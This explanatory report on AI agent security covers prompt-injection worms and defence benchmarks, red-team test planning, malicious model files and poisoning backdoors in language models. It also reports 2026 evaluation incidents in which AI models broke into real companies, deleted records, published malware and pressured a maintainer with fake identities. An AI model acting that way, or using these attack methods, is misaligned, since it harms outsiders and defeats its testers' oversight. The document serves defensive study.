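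Attacks spread less far through direct messages than through skills. In tests that allowed up to five hops between agents, chains averaged 3.0 hops with direct messages and 4.8 with skills. Each model reworded the message before sending it on, and the orders gradually became vaguer. An attacker may be able to write text that withstands this rewording. Zha and Wang used one model to write candidate texts, another to summarise and paraphrase them, and a third to judge what survived. They report a chain of three hops across different agent frameworks.

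Blocking dangerous commands was only a partial defence. Agents running Kimi-K2.5 often refused to run the planted command after a restart, but some that refused still passed the instructions on. Zhang and colleagues report that OpenClaw's own sandbox stopped the infection completely, which makes sense because the worm can't last if the agent can't rewrite its configuration. None of the public configurations they examined had the necessary controls switched on.

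Zhang and colleagues also project that an infection could reach most of 40,000 OpenClaw agents within about eight rounds of contact. This estimate assumes that every agent contacts five others in each round and that the population behaves like the test agents. Agents in real networks are less evenly connected, and the five models tested didn't include any from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The trials are good evidence that a worm can spread between agents with default settings, but weak evidence of how fast it would spread outside a laboratory.

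### Train the model or restrict the agent?

Developers disagree about what the main defence should be. Some train models to ignore instructions in data and add filters that delete suspicious text. This requires little work from the customer, since nobody has to specify in advance what the agent may do. Others, including David C, would use ordinary code to limit the agent's permissions and the flow of data. They argue that nobody can predict how often a trained model will fail against an attack that doesn't exist yet.

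Much of the evidence comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024. It gives an agent a task and simulated tools, and places an attacker's text in the data the agent will read. Researchers count how often the agent carries out the attacker's goal. They also count how many ordinary tasks it completes without an attack, because a defence that blocks everything would otherwise look perfect.

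AgentDojo's standard attack is a fixed text, so a defence can score well by recognising its wording. AutoDojo, which Ma and colleagues built on top of AgentDojo, rewrites the attack for each target. It starts with known attacks and ranks them by how many user tasks they hijack. A second model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, uses the ranking to suggest possible reasons why some texts worked and write a new one. After six rounds, AutoDojo uses the best new text for the test. The attacker sees only which attempts succeeded, not which defence is in place.

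Ma and colleagues tested ten defences on five models, with 389 combinations of user task and attacker's goal in banking, workplace chat and travel. Seven of the defences show the range:

- Reminder puts a sentence before each tool result telling the model not to follow instructions in it.
- PIGuard is a small classifier that deletes suspicious sentences.
- DataFilter is a language model that removes injected instructions.
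- Progent uses a model to turn the user's request into rules about permitted tool calls, which ordinary code then enforces.
- DRIFT plans the agent's steps from the request and uses a model to check each action against the plan.
- CaMeL has one model write a program from the user's request alone, while another reads untrusted data but can't call tools. Code then checks where each detail of a tool call came from.
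- ROPE blocks a call if a sensitive detail came from untrusted content.

The table gives percentages for an older and a newer model. "Useful" is the share of ordinary tasks completed when there was no attack, and the other columns show how often attacks succeeded.

| Defence | GPT-4o-mini: useful | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack | GPT-5.4-mini: useful | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
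| None | 66.7 | 58.6 | 52.4 | 77.2 | 6.9 | 8.7 |
| Reminder | 68.4 | 39.3 | 40.4 | 80.7 | 0.8 | 2.1 |
| PIGuard | 43.9 | 0.0 | 28.0 | 47.4 | 0.0 | 5.1 |
| DataFilter | 64.9 | 12.6 | 33.4 | 71.9 | 0.8 | 4.6 |
| Progent | 63.2 | 8.2 | 7.7 | 73.7 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| DRIFT | 49.1 | 2.6 | 6.4 | 50.9 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| CaMeL | 26.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 52.6 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| ROPE | 59.6 | 6.4 | 4.4 | 66.7 | 0.5 | 1.8 |

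Filters perform poorly. The PIGuard filter stopped every fixed attack, but the adaptive attack succeeded in 28% of cases with GPT-4o-mini. In the banking tasks, the adaptive attack succeeded in 56.3% of cases, not far below the 67.4% with no defence. PIGuard also deleted text that the agents needed for their work, mostly in the chat and travel tasks.

The case for training is stronger than Ma and colleagues' emphasis on failed defences might suggest. When GPT-5.4-mini had only the reminder as a defence, eight of 389 adaptive attacks succeeded (2.1%). CaMeL and ROPE each let seven through with the same model, and both made the agent less useful. Even with no defence, Claude Haiku 4.5 fell for only 1.8% of adaptive attacks. Ma and colleagues didn't isolate the cause of this resistance, but the most likely explanation is how developers train newer models. They also left out SecAlign, a method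 for training models to ignore instructions in data, so their results may understate what training can do.

Yun and colleagues ran three recent models, GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, in AgentDojo's simulated bank, although they weren't trying to measure attack success. In 54 runs that each used one of three fixed attack texts, they traced four incidents to the planted text, all with GPT-5.4-mini on a single bill-paying task. Their larger set of 694 runs contained 23 incidents, but these don't give a reliable success rate, because five occurred where no attack text had reached the agent and the researchers could not classify 277 runs.

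Restrictions have the advantage of depending less on the model. The reminder worked well with GPT-5.4-mini, but with GPT-4o-mini it let through 40.4% of adaptive attacks. CaMeL let through at most 1.8% with each of the five models, and none on the banking tasks. This difference matters to a company that makes payments, because 1.4% of adaptive attacks on banking tasks still succeeded against GPT-5.4-mini with the reminder. If each attempt were independent, an attacker who sent a hundred invoices would have about a three-in-four chance of succeeding at least once.

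A stronger attacker might do better. Nasr and colleagues (2026), whose work Ma and colleagues describe, gave attackers full knowledge of the defence, ample computing power and help from human experts. These attackers beat most defences based on prompts and filters more than 90% of the time. The study didn't test any system that restricts what an agent can do, so it doesn't show which approach works better. More information doesn't always help an attacker. When Ma and colleagues told their attacking model why its attempts had failed, its success rate against PIGuard fell from 28.0% to 23.4%, largely because it focused on passing the filter and wrote less effective instructions.

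Restrictions make agents less useful, sometimes much less. With DeepSeek-v4-Flash, CaMeL cut the share of completed tasks from 89.5% to 38.6%. ROPE lowered the share by 7 percentage points with GPT-4o-mini and 10.5 with GPT-5.4-mini. Ma and several of the same colleagues designed ROPE, so an independent test would be welcome. On AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks, agents using Progent completed fewer than 7% of tasks with either of the two models tested, compared with 46.7% and 36.7% without a defence. Ma and colleagues didn't test CaMeL on AgentDyn because someone would first have had to write extensive rules for each set of tasks.

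How the user phrases a request also affects the risk. Ma and colleagues distinguish three kinds of request by how much the user specifies. With PIGuard and GPT-4o-mini, the adaptive attack succeeded in 17.3% of cases when the user stated every detail, 31.1% when the user named the action but left details to a document, and 54.2% when the user left the choice of action open, as in "do everything on my to-do list". The last figure rests on only 24 cases, and one group of AgentDyn tasks did not show this pattern. Still, "pay invoice 1042 to the account on file" is a safer request than "deal with today's post", because the agent relies less on documents to decide what to do.

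The two approaches can work together, and the right balance depends on the task. A well-trained model with a reminder may be enough for an agent that summarises public web pages and can't send anything. An agent with a bank tool should have hard limits, even if they make it less convenient. Companies with fixed procedures can write those limits more easily than companies whose agents take open-ended requests.

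### From Monday's letter to Thursday's payment

In the invented invoice case, the poisoned document is an emailed letter with a real supplier's letterhead and a new account number. When a genuine €48,000 invoice from that supplier falls due on Thursday, the planner agent searches for the supplier's payment details, retrieves the letter and orders a payment to the new account.

| Step | Control | Effect on this attack |
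|---|---|---|
| Monday: the letter arrives | Filter for hidden instructions | Probably none, because the letter gives a false fact and no orders |
| Monday: the letter arrives | Check that the email came from the supplier's own account | Stops a forged sender, but not someone who has broken into the supplier's mailbox |
| Monday: the reader stores the letter | Hold new bank details until an employee phones the supplier on a number already on file | Stops it |
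| Thursday: the planner retrieves the letter | Reject account numbers from documents labelled as coming from outside | Stops it, if Monday's label is still attached |
| Thursday: the planner sends the order | Signed messages between agents | None, because the planner really did send the order |
| Thursday: the payments agent calls the bank tool | Credential that pays only approved accounts | Stops it |
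| Thursday: the payment awaits approval | Employee approves large payments | Stops it only if the employee notices that the account is new |

The table omits a better-trained model because its effect is hard to predict. Such a model might detect that the account number differs from the one on earlier invoices and request help, or it might accept the letter, as many people would, because suppliers sometimes change banks.

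The limit on the credential is the simplest of the effective controls because it needs no labels, but it protects only payments. The false letter would stay in the knowledge base, where another agent might use it to answer a question from the supplier. Holding the new details on Monday prevents that as well.

Neither control would catch an attacker who left the account number alone and inflated the amount, perhaps working with someone at the supplier. To catch this, the company's code would have to compare each invoice with the purchase order and the delivery record, and the agents must not be able to edit either one.

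## How is a test planned, scored and kept within its limits?

Testers have to attack the system to find out whether the controls against the €48,000 payment work. The NIST handbook by Scarfone and colleagues divides a penetration test into planning, discovery, attack and reporting, and the same order works for agents. But an agent may ignore a poisoned document nine times and follow its instructions the tenth, so testers have to repeat each attack and count how often it succeeds. They also have to keep the agent within the agreed limits. In 2026, tests of models from several leading AI companies reached real organisations that had not agreed to take part.

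### From permission to retest

The system's owner first authorises the test in writing, and the owner and testers agree the rules of engagement. These rules should list the systems the testers may attack and name a person who can stop the test at any hour. For AI agents, they should also specify what the agent may do after an attack succeeds, such as whether it may email outsiders or open an account on a public website.

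The testers then draw up a threat model based on who might attack and what they can already reach. The test for a fraudster who can only send email should differ from the test for a supplier's employee who knows what the company has ordered.

Next, the testers map the components by listing every model and its version, every tool, credential and memory store, and the routes by which outside text reaches each of them. Design documents tend to omit some routes, which a tester can find by putting a harmless but unusual phrase in an invoice and later searching for it in the prompts, summaries and outgoing emails.

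Each test case pairs an attack with a result that the testers can observe outside the model:

| Test case | What the testers plant | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Changed account | A supplier's letter with new bank details | The simulated bank's ledger shows money in the testers' account |
| Inflated amount | An invoice for more than the company ordered | The ledger shows the higher payment |
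| Hostile tool description | Altered text on a copy of the supplier-records server | The ledger shows a payment to the account that server supplied |
| Leaked contract | A letter that prompts a reply about another supplier's terms | The mail log shows confidential text leaving the system |

The testers run these cases on a duplicate of the system with a simulated bank. Before each run, they restore the knowledge base and memory to a saved state, because a letter left over from one run could change the next. They keep the documents, model version, settings, tool calls, and copies of the ledger from before and after each run.

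An agent's own account of a run is poor evidence of whether it caused harm. In Ma and colleagues' simulated bank, the agent paid the attacker and reported that it had settled the bill. A model can also report that a transfer went through when the bank tool rejected it. Testers should count harm only when something in the environment has changed, such as the ledger, a database or the outgoing mail. They should count rejected payments separately, because in those runs the attack worked on the model but the code blocked the payment.

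For each finding, the report gives the number of attempts and successes, the conditions, the harm and a suggested fix. After the fix, the testers repeat the original attack and try new versions, since a filter may block only the old wording. They also process ordinary invoices to check that honest suppliers still get paid. Changing the model can undo a fix, so the company should rerun the important cases whenever its provider releases a new version.

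### What automated tools can do

Software can run hundreds of attempts that would be tedious to do by hand. Two open-source tools for this are garak, from the chipmaker NVIDIA, and PyRIT (Python Risk Identification Tool), from Microsoft. Garak is a scanner with probes that send a model known kinds of hostile prompts and detectors that check the replies and count the failures. PyRIT is a kit for building attacks. A tester connects it to a target, chooses converters that reword or encode the text, and adds a scorer to evaluate the replies. PyRIT can also use a second model to write each new message based on the previous reply.

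Garak and PyRIT mostly score text unless a tester extends them. A garak scan of the hosted model might show that the model follows crude injected instructions, but it wouldn't show whether the payments agent can pay an unapproved account. PyRIT could test for that payment if somebody wrote a connection to the invoice inbox and a scorer that reads the simulated ledger.

Human testers do this fitting and decide which outcomes would hurt the company. They used to be clearly better at inventing plausible disguises for an attack, but AutoDojo's software produced its false billing details without human help. Decisions about authority are harder to automate. A person has to be accountable for the scope, check a sample of the automatic scores and decide whether to continue when something unexpected happens during a test.

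### Scoring an agent that doesn't always do the same thing

If an attack succeeds with probability p on each try, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the tries are also independent, meaning that one result doesn't affect the next, k tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^k, which is about 87% when p = 0.02 and k = 100.

A test in which no attack succeeds still leaves some doubt about the true success rate. The usual 95% upper bound is the success rate, p, at which that many failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time. For 100 independent attacks, solving (1 − p)^100 = 0.05 gives a bound of about 3%. If the true rate were that high, there would be a 95% chance that at least one of the next 100 attacks would succeed. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 attacks without a success.

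Tests of agents often break the assumption of independence. If 2% of all possible letters fool the planner every time and the rest never do, an attacker who picks one letter and sends it 100 times has a 2% chance of success, not the 87% that independence would imply. The effect on the upper bound is more worrying. If the testers wrote five letters and ran each one 20 times, their 100 runs amount to only five independent tries, and if all five fail, the upper bound is about 45%. It is better to spread the runs over many documents and to report the number of documents as well as runs.

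The formula also assumes that p stays the same, which does not hold against an adaptive attacker. The PIGuard filter had a perfect score against Ma and colleagues' fixed attack over 389 combinations, so the formula would put the upper bound below 1%. That bound applied only to the fixed text, and the adaptive attack's success rate was far above it. A report should therefore describe how hard the testers tried to improve their attacks, because no calculation can correct for a lack of effort.

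### The tests run by Irregular

Irregular, a security company, tests AI models for their developers before release. In its capture-the-flag exercises, a model has to break into a fictional company's simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. In 2026, some of these simulations had a live internet connection by mistake.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The prompts said there was no internet access but did not limit where the models could look for the hidden data. Anthropic discovered the break-ins after OpenAI disclosed that its models had intruded on the AI platform Hugging Face during a test.

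In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose website shared a name with the fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. According to a later assessment by Anthropic, the model also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of these belonged to a security company, and the model then used that company's credentials. An internal research model broke into a third organisation's application and stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

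Neither of the two organisations Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed anything. In a letter to the company, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained that the earliest incident had gone undetected for roughly three months. The true gap was longer, because in August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, among transcripts its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

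Meta announced in early August that one of its models had also exploited a flaw in another company's service. According to CTV News' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, Meta said a misconfiguration by Irregular had given the model internet access. The harm is less clear, since OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) mentions changes to the other company's systems but is an AI-generated summary and gives no details. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its model had exploited a real website in a similar incident in the same environment.

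Google confirmed on 18 September that its Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies in May, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026). In one run it guessed a password, and in two others it used publicly exposed credentials. Google said that Gemini caused no damage and stopped once it determined that the companies were real. None of the news reports cites an independent review of either claim.

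Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes all these disclosures to one underlying issue in a single test scenario. Irregular's engineers had checked the fictional company's name but missed an obscure real domain that matched it. This explains the Opus 4.7 runs, but Anthropic reports that its three incidents came from three different scenarios. All three involved the open connection, so a better name would have prevented only some of the harm.

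Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that the case of one faulty environment is about managing suppliers rather than what models can do. The supplier and its customers were certainly responsible for preventing the fault, but the models' conduct mattered too. Anthropic at first described its incidents as closer to an operational failure, because the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. It later regretted relying on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. When Anthropic reran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

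The one encouraging result was that the internal research model stopped by itself in the original run, but in most of the reruns it continued its attack. Anyone who scores only one run per test case can mistake an unusual result for typical behavior.

### The UK AI Security Institute's 122 runs

Test boundaries failed in different ways that summer. EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* (2026) distinguishes the misconfigurations behind the Anthropic and Meta cases from an overly broad allowlist (a list of permitted connections) in a test of a Moonshot AI model. At the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, the internet connection was deliberately left open.

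AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of seven models on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for attack exercises. AISI wanted the agents to be able to download tools, as a human attacker would, and it switched off the developers' filters against misuse. The prompt named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, according to OpenAI, but it didn't explain what they could do on the open internet.

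In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent offered malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no real-world harm from these actions, although some had a limited effect outside the range. It acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented something worse.

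AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. Staff ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour. They later worked with GitHub, which hosts the software project, to remove what the agents had left and notify the users the agents had contacted.

Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten runs, out of 43 in which AISI tested it (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol for the other, out of 35 (3%). These runs show that the behaviour can happen, but the two rates can't be compared fairly, partly because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and followed them. OpenAI adds that GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another developer's agent had left in public. Some prompts were also faulty and led the agent to believe that the task had no legitimate solution.

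### What should change in a test plan

**Networks.** A test network should start with no route to the internet. Since August, Anthropic has asked outside testers to do this by default and to verify the configuration before every evaluation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) allows an outside connection only to the model. AISI now requires a justification for internet access and is building finer controls into its ranges.

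Irregular argues that some threats can't be simulated realistically on a closed network, because real attackers use the internet. This may justify controlled internet access in a study of what the most capable models can do. The invoice company doesn't need it, because it can simulate the bank and the suppliers on its own machines. It can also give its fictional suppliers web addresses ending in ".test", which internet standards reserve for testing, so that no address can match a real site.

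Watching how agents behave is a poor way to check that a network is closed. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Even if each run had independently carried that risk, a rehearsal of 1,000 runs would have had only about a 4% chance of revealing the problem. An engineer who tries to reach an outside address from inside the test machine can find an open connection in seconds.

**Credentials.** The keys in a test should open only simulated accounts, and the key to the model should stay outside the environment, as Anthropic now asks. In AISI's runs, agents also created accounts for themselves. Testers should forbid this in the rules of engagement and check for such accounts after each run. Otherwise the next agent may inherit them, which would endanger outsiders and make the statistics unreliable.

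**Monitoring.** Irregular, Anthropic and AISI all found that they had monitored their tests too little or too late. AISI is introducing monitoring that can block an action during a run, and Anthropic has deployed a classifier that does this in its own tests. Irregular says that actions outside a test's limits are hard to spot because the logs are full of attacks that the test calls for. It says such incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps.

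It is easier to judge where an agent connected than what it intended. A connection from the invoice test to any address outside the agreed list is a breach, whatever the agent was trying to do. Anthropic found that a monitor that read the models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the monitor also accepted the model's argument that it was in a simulation. A rule based on network addresses avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the agent's reasoning.

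The test plan should list the events that end a run automatically, such as a connection outside the range or the use of an unknown credential, and should let the agent end the run itself. In the January incident, according to Anthropic, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task. Testers should also check that each task can be solved within its limits, because agents that can't reach their target often look for a way outside them. Anthropic and AISI have adopted this check.

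Anthropic also advises testers to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", which still applies if the network turns out to be open. The statement "You do not have internet access" would then be false, and may lead the model to conclude that whatever it finds is part of the exercise. A prompt can't enforce a limit, so it doesn't replace a closed network.

**Notification.** Before the test, the parties should agree who will contact any outsider the agent harms, how quickly, and what evidence they will share. Anthropic notified Irregular and began contacting the three organisations on 27 July, three days after identifying the incidents. Irregular told OpenAI about its case on 29 July. AISI told OpenAI on 3 August, six days after detecting the activity. Irregular now recommends deciding in advance how to share transcripts, which can contain a victim's data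 and a customer's secrets.

Telling the public is a separate decision from telling the affected companies. Google informed the three companies but published nothing until The Wall Street Journal reported the case. Google said disclosure wasn't necessary because Gemini's safety mechanisms had stopped the model, according to Qazinform's *Google says Gemini breached 3 companies during security test*. The affected companies needed to know most urgently, but other testers could have been running environments with the same fault. Anthropic began searching its transcripts two days after OpenAI published its account of the Hugging Face intrusion, and until then nobody at Anthropic or Irregular had known that the connection was open.

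## How can a downloaded model or dataset carry an attack?

A downloaded model, such as the invoice system's document classifier, can carry an attack in two ways. Its file may contain code that runs when a program loads the model. Even if the file contains only numbers, someone may have trained the model to misbehave when given a particular input. Safer file formats and scanners protect against much of the hostile code, but not against hostile training, because the bad behaviour comes from the same numbers that make the model useful.

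Datasets carry both risks too. Some come with loading scripts, which are ordinary programs, and a company that trains a model on poisoned examples builds in the bad behaviour itself.

### Why loading a model can run code

To save a model, a program turns the objects in its memory into a sequence of bytes from which another program can rebuild them. Python's own format for this is pickle. A pickle file is a list of instructions that a small interpreter inside Python carries out one at a time (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026, *DITTO*). Some instructions import a function from a Python library, and others call that function with arguments taken from the file. Pickle needs these calls to rebuild complicated objects, but an attacker can use them to run operating-system commands. The commands run with the permissions of the program that loads the model, often before the model has processed any input.

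The safetensors format removes this danger because it stores only arrays of numbers and a description of them, with no instruction for importing or calling a function. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) lists it among the formats that prevent code execution by design.

Pickle is still common. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 on Hugging Face, the largest public model hub. They found pickle-based models in 929 (9.3%). One model had 7.2 million downloads a month, and publishers of these models included OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. A company that refuses all pickle files will have to do without some reputable models or convert them to safetensors on an isolated machine.

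Another option is a restricted loader, which lets a pickle file use only functions on an approved list. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning framework, does this by default. Restricted loaders can reject harmless models. PickleBall, for example, refused 51 of 252 in its developers' evaluation. They also may not stop every attack. Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026) report in *ShadowPickle* that they got past PyTorch's loader by replacing the code behind an approved name. Qin and colleagues know of no attack that works by combining the functions on PyTorch's list. The two findings may both be right, because they concern different methods of attack.

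### What safetensors doesn't cover

Safetensors protects only the file that holds the weights, and a model repository usually contains other files.

**Custom loading code.** Model hubs let developers supply their own Python code for unusual models. Once a user allows it through a setting such as "trust_remote_code", that code can run regardless of the format of the weights. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026) warns that users implicitly trust such settings. The safest choice is a model that the standard library can load without extra code. If the company needs the extra code, an engineer should read it before anyone runs it.

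**Configuration files.** A configuration file can tell a library which other files to load. Pradhan and colleagues describe an earlier attack in which the configuration pointed the library to a malicious pickle file. Checking only the main weights would miss that file.

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes how a larger model behaves. Its repository can also include pickle files. Qin and colleagues inspected an adapter repository in which a pickle file only looked up some fixed training settings. The file was harmless, but all three scanners they tried flagged it.

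A model file can be dangerous even if it contains no Python. A saved TensorFlow model, for example, contains a graph of operations for the framework to perform. Ali and Case cite research in which attackers misused legitimate built-in operations to leak files and run code.

Loading a new model in a container with no credentials and no network connection covers all four. In the invoice system, the classifier only needs to receive a document and return a label, so it can stay in that container permanently.

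### How much malware is on the hubs?

Hugging Face listed 2,942,466 public models when Erfan, Ryan and Rahman collected its records for *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026). Estimates of how many are malicious depend heavily on what the researchers count.

Ali and Case built a scanner called ModelShield, which loads each model, gives it made-up input and records its calls to the operating system. They scanned 145,000 models that users had uploaded to three hubs between 25 March and 5 May 2026. ModelShield found 41 malicious models, all among the 105,000 from Hugging Face, or about one in 2,600. Ali and Case describe only two as real-world malware, so the others were presumably demonstrations. One opened a connection that let an outsider run commands on the victim's machine. It went undetected for three days and was downloaded 108 times before ModelShield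 found it. The other collected information about the victim's machine and sent it out.

Protect AI, a security company that scans models for Hugging Face, examined more than four million models and found about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious issues" in 51,700 of them, according to The Next Web (2026). That is about 1.3% of the models, more than thirty times the rate that Ali and Case found. The rate is probably higher mainly because Protect AI counts a suspicious feature as an issue even if it never does any harm, whereas ModelShield reports a model only when it detects a harmful action. In the sample of popular repositories that Qin and colleagues studied, all 21 files that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe" turned out to be harmless.

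### How often scanners are wrong

Most scanners read a pickle file without running it and compare the functions it refers to with lists of safe or dangerous ones. This method is weak because harmless and malicious files can use the same function. For instance, many harmless image-recognition models use getattr, a Python function that fetches part of an object and also appears in attacks.

The table combines two tests. Ali and Case used 84 files labelled malicious and 252 harmless ones. Qin and colleagues used 92 malicious and 959 harmless files. Their percentages leave out files that a scanner failed to process, which for ModelScan was about a fifth of the files.

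| Scanner | Malicious files caught, of 84 | Harmless files flagged, of 252 | Malicious files missed, second test | Harmless files flagged, second test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 75 | 16 | 8.4% | 4.9% |
| PickleScan | 79 | 16 | 0% | 28.7% |
| Fickling | 2 | 252 | 1.2% | 99.5% |
| ModelAudit | 82 | 91 | not tested | not tested |
| ModelShield | 47 | 0 | not tested | not tested |
| DITTO | not tested | not tested | 0% | 0.7% |

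The two tests found very different rates at which Fickling catches malicious files. Ali and Case report that it could not parse many of the files, while Qin and colleagues got a result for 98.9% of theirs. Both found that it flags nearly every harmless file, so in its default form it is useless for telling malicious files from harmless ones.

ModelShield caught 47 of the 84 files, and most of the 37 it missed did no damage. Twenty-three ran but did only harmless things, such as printing a message. Four were broken, and one had the wrong label. The other nine are more worrying because they needed Windows or a software package that the test machine lacked. A scanner that watches behaviour can miss an attack that works only on the victim's kind of machine.

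DITTO, the scanner that Qin and colleagues built, traces how a file uses each suspicious function and uses a language model to judge whether the use is legitimate. With GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, mostly simple demonstrations, but with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite it made no mistakes. Because the language model reads text that the attacker wrote, the scanner is exposed to prompt injection, though one preliminary attempt failed.

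In both studies, the researchers tested their own scanner. Ali and Case also report that ModelScan caught 29% of the 41 malicious models from Hugging Face, PickleScan 56%, Fickling 80% and ModelAudit 93%. ModelShield had found all 41, so the comparison leaves out any attack that ModelShield missed.

Even a low error rate produces many false alarms when malware is rare. If one file in 2,600 were malicious, DITTO's 0.7% false alarm rate would mean about 18 false alarms for each real attack, and PickleScan's 28.7% would mean more than 700. For pickle files, there are probably fewer false alarms per attack, because malware is likely to be more common among them than among models in general. A hub with millions of models can't investigate every alarm, although a company that downloads five models a year can.

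### A familiar name, a different model

A scan covers only the files scanned, and the company may receive different files the next time it downloads the model. Hugging Face identifies a model by its author's account and the model's name, and many programs request it by those alone. Saraf and Balassiano (2025) found in *Model Namespace Reuse* that anyone could register the name of a deleted account. The new owner could then upload a malicious model under the old name, and programs that still used that name would download it.

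When an author deletes an account, programs that need its models usually stop working, which alerts their users. If the author instead moves a model to a new account, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name, so the programs keep working and their users get no such warning. If the author then deletes the old account and an attacker registers its name, the redirect stops and the same requests fetch the attacker's model.

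Saraf and Balassiano, of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated the attack on two cloud services, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. Both offered models whose authors no longer existed on Hugging Face. For each service, the researchers registered an abandoned author name, uploaded a model with hidden code and gained access to the environment that ran the model. On Vertex AI, this environment was a container with limited access. After they reported the problem in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for models without an owner and blocking them. Saraf and Balassiano also found reusable names in thousands of open-source projects.

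Pinning a model to an exact revision protects users if an attacker takes over the model's name. Each model on Hugging Face is a repository in Git, a system that records successive versions of files. Git computes an identifier for each version from its contents and history. A program that requests a model by name and full identifier receives that version or an error, and the attacker can't feasibly make different files with the same identifier. Pinning to a branch such as "main" doesn't give this protection, because the owner can change what the branch contains.

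Pinning keeps the files the same but doesn't ensure that they were safe to begin with. A pinned download also fails if the author removes the model. For sensitive systems, Saraf and Balassiano recommend scanning the model and then keeping a private copy. They also advise companies to search their code for model names in unexpected places, such as default settings.

Web addresses can have the same weakness. *Your Space is My Zone* (2026) describes websites that embed small AI applications hosted by Hugging Face. After the owner deletes an application, an attacker can create another that receives the same address, and the websites then display the attacker's page. These websites can't pin a revision because they refer only to an address.

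### Backdoors and poisoned data

A pinned safetensors file from the right author can still contain a backdoor, a trained behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) describes triggers based on particular words, writing style or sentence structure. Researchers have planted backdoors that make a model obey harmful requests, slant its opinions or write code with exploitable flaws.

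In the invoice system, a backdoored classifier might label any file that contains a certain phrase as an invoice. An attacker could add that phrase to a letter to get it past the first sorting step. The classifier would handle every other document correctly, so an ordinary accuracy test would give it a good score.

An attacker can train a backdoor into a model and upload it, or poison data that an honest developer will use. Language models first learn from huge collections of public text, a stage called pretraining, and anyone can publish text on the web. Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of this text, which would make large models hard to poison because they train on more of it.

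Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from Anthropic, AISI, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. For each set-up, they placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random points in the training data. They repeated every combination three times, training 72 models in total.

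A poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. The aim was to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. The researchers measured this with perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

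A hundred documents were too few, but 250 worked at every model size, with increases of more than 200 by the end of training. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Seeing more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest model did not protect it.

In fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a model to particular tasks, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their percentage. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack. This result is more relevant to the invoice company, which might fine-tune its classifier on a dataset of labelled documents from a hub.

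### What the 250 documents don't prove

The experiment doesn't show that 250 web pages could plant a useful backdoor in a commercial model. Souly and colleagues chose a simple behaviour, producing gibberish, partly because they could measure it during pretraining. They did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant, and they call earlier findings on this inconclusive. When they kept training another model on clean text, its backdoor weakened slowly, and how slowly depended on how they had planted it. They also did not test backdoors that make an agent take harmful actions, which might need more examples.

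Scale is another reason for caution, because the largest model trained on about 260 billion tokens and developers now train even fairly small models on trillions. The number of poisoned documents required stayed nearly constant over a twentyfold range of clean data, so a sudden change just beyond that range is unlikely, but current commercial models train on far more data.

Gaperon-8B, an open model, provides some independent evidence that pretraining can plant a working trigger in a model of that size. Its developers planted a harmless trigger during pretraining, and *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) describes how a nine-token Latin phrase makes the model switch from English to French. But one model isn't enough to show how the number of documents needed to plant a trigger changes with model size.

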